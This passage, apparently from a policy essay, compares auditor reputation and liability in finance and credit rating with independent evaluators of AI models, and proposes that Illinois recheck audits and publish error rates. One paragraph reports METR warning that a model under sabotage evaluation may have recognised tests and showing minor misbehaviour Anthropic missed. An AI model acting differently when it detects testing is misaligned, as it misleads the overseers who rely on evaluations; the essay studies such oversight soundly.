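There is some evidence that clients care about an auditor's reputation, at least once a regulator has exposed its bad work. Douglas Skinner and Suraj Srinivasan (2012) studied ChuoAoyama, one of Japan's largest audit firms, after regulators suspended it in 2006 over a fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo. About a quarter of its clients left, even though lawsuits against auditors were rare in Japan.

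Enron is a harder case for this argument. The company paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had far more to lose than to gain by tolerating fraud. But the partners who handled the account depended heavily on Enron. Accenture is also large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but the careers of the people who run the evaluation might suffer if Anthropic cancelled it.

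Credit ratings provide a more systematic test. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, which suggests that its concern for its reputation didn't fully cancel the effect of the fees.

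METR's record is the best evidence that reputation can restrain an AI evaluator. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) warned that the model might have recognised some of the tests, and it listed minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It criticised another Anthropic report in May. Anthropic still gave METR more access in October, so developers don't always drop an evaluator that criticises them. However, Anthropic invited this scrutiny, and a developer with more to hide might react differently.

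Liability is probably a weaker restraint than reputation. A small nonprofit auditor couldn't pay much of the cost of a catastrophe, and the FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs from most lawsuits over one. Both restraints also depend on someone discovering the bad work, which could take years when the evidence is secret. Illinois could expose bad work sooner by rechecking part of every audit and publishing each firm's error rate. A lenient firm might then lose its reputation after a few wrong findings, before its leniency contributed to a disaster.
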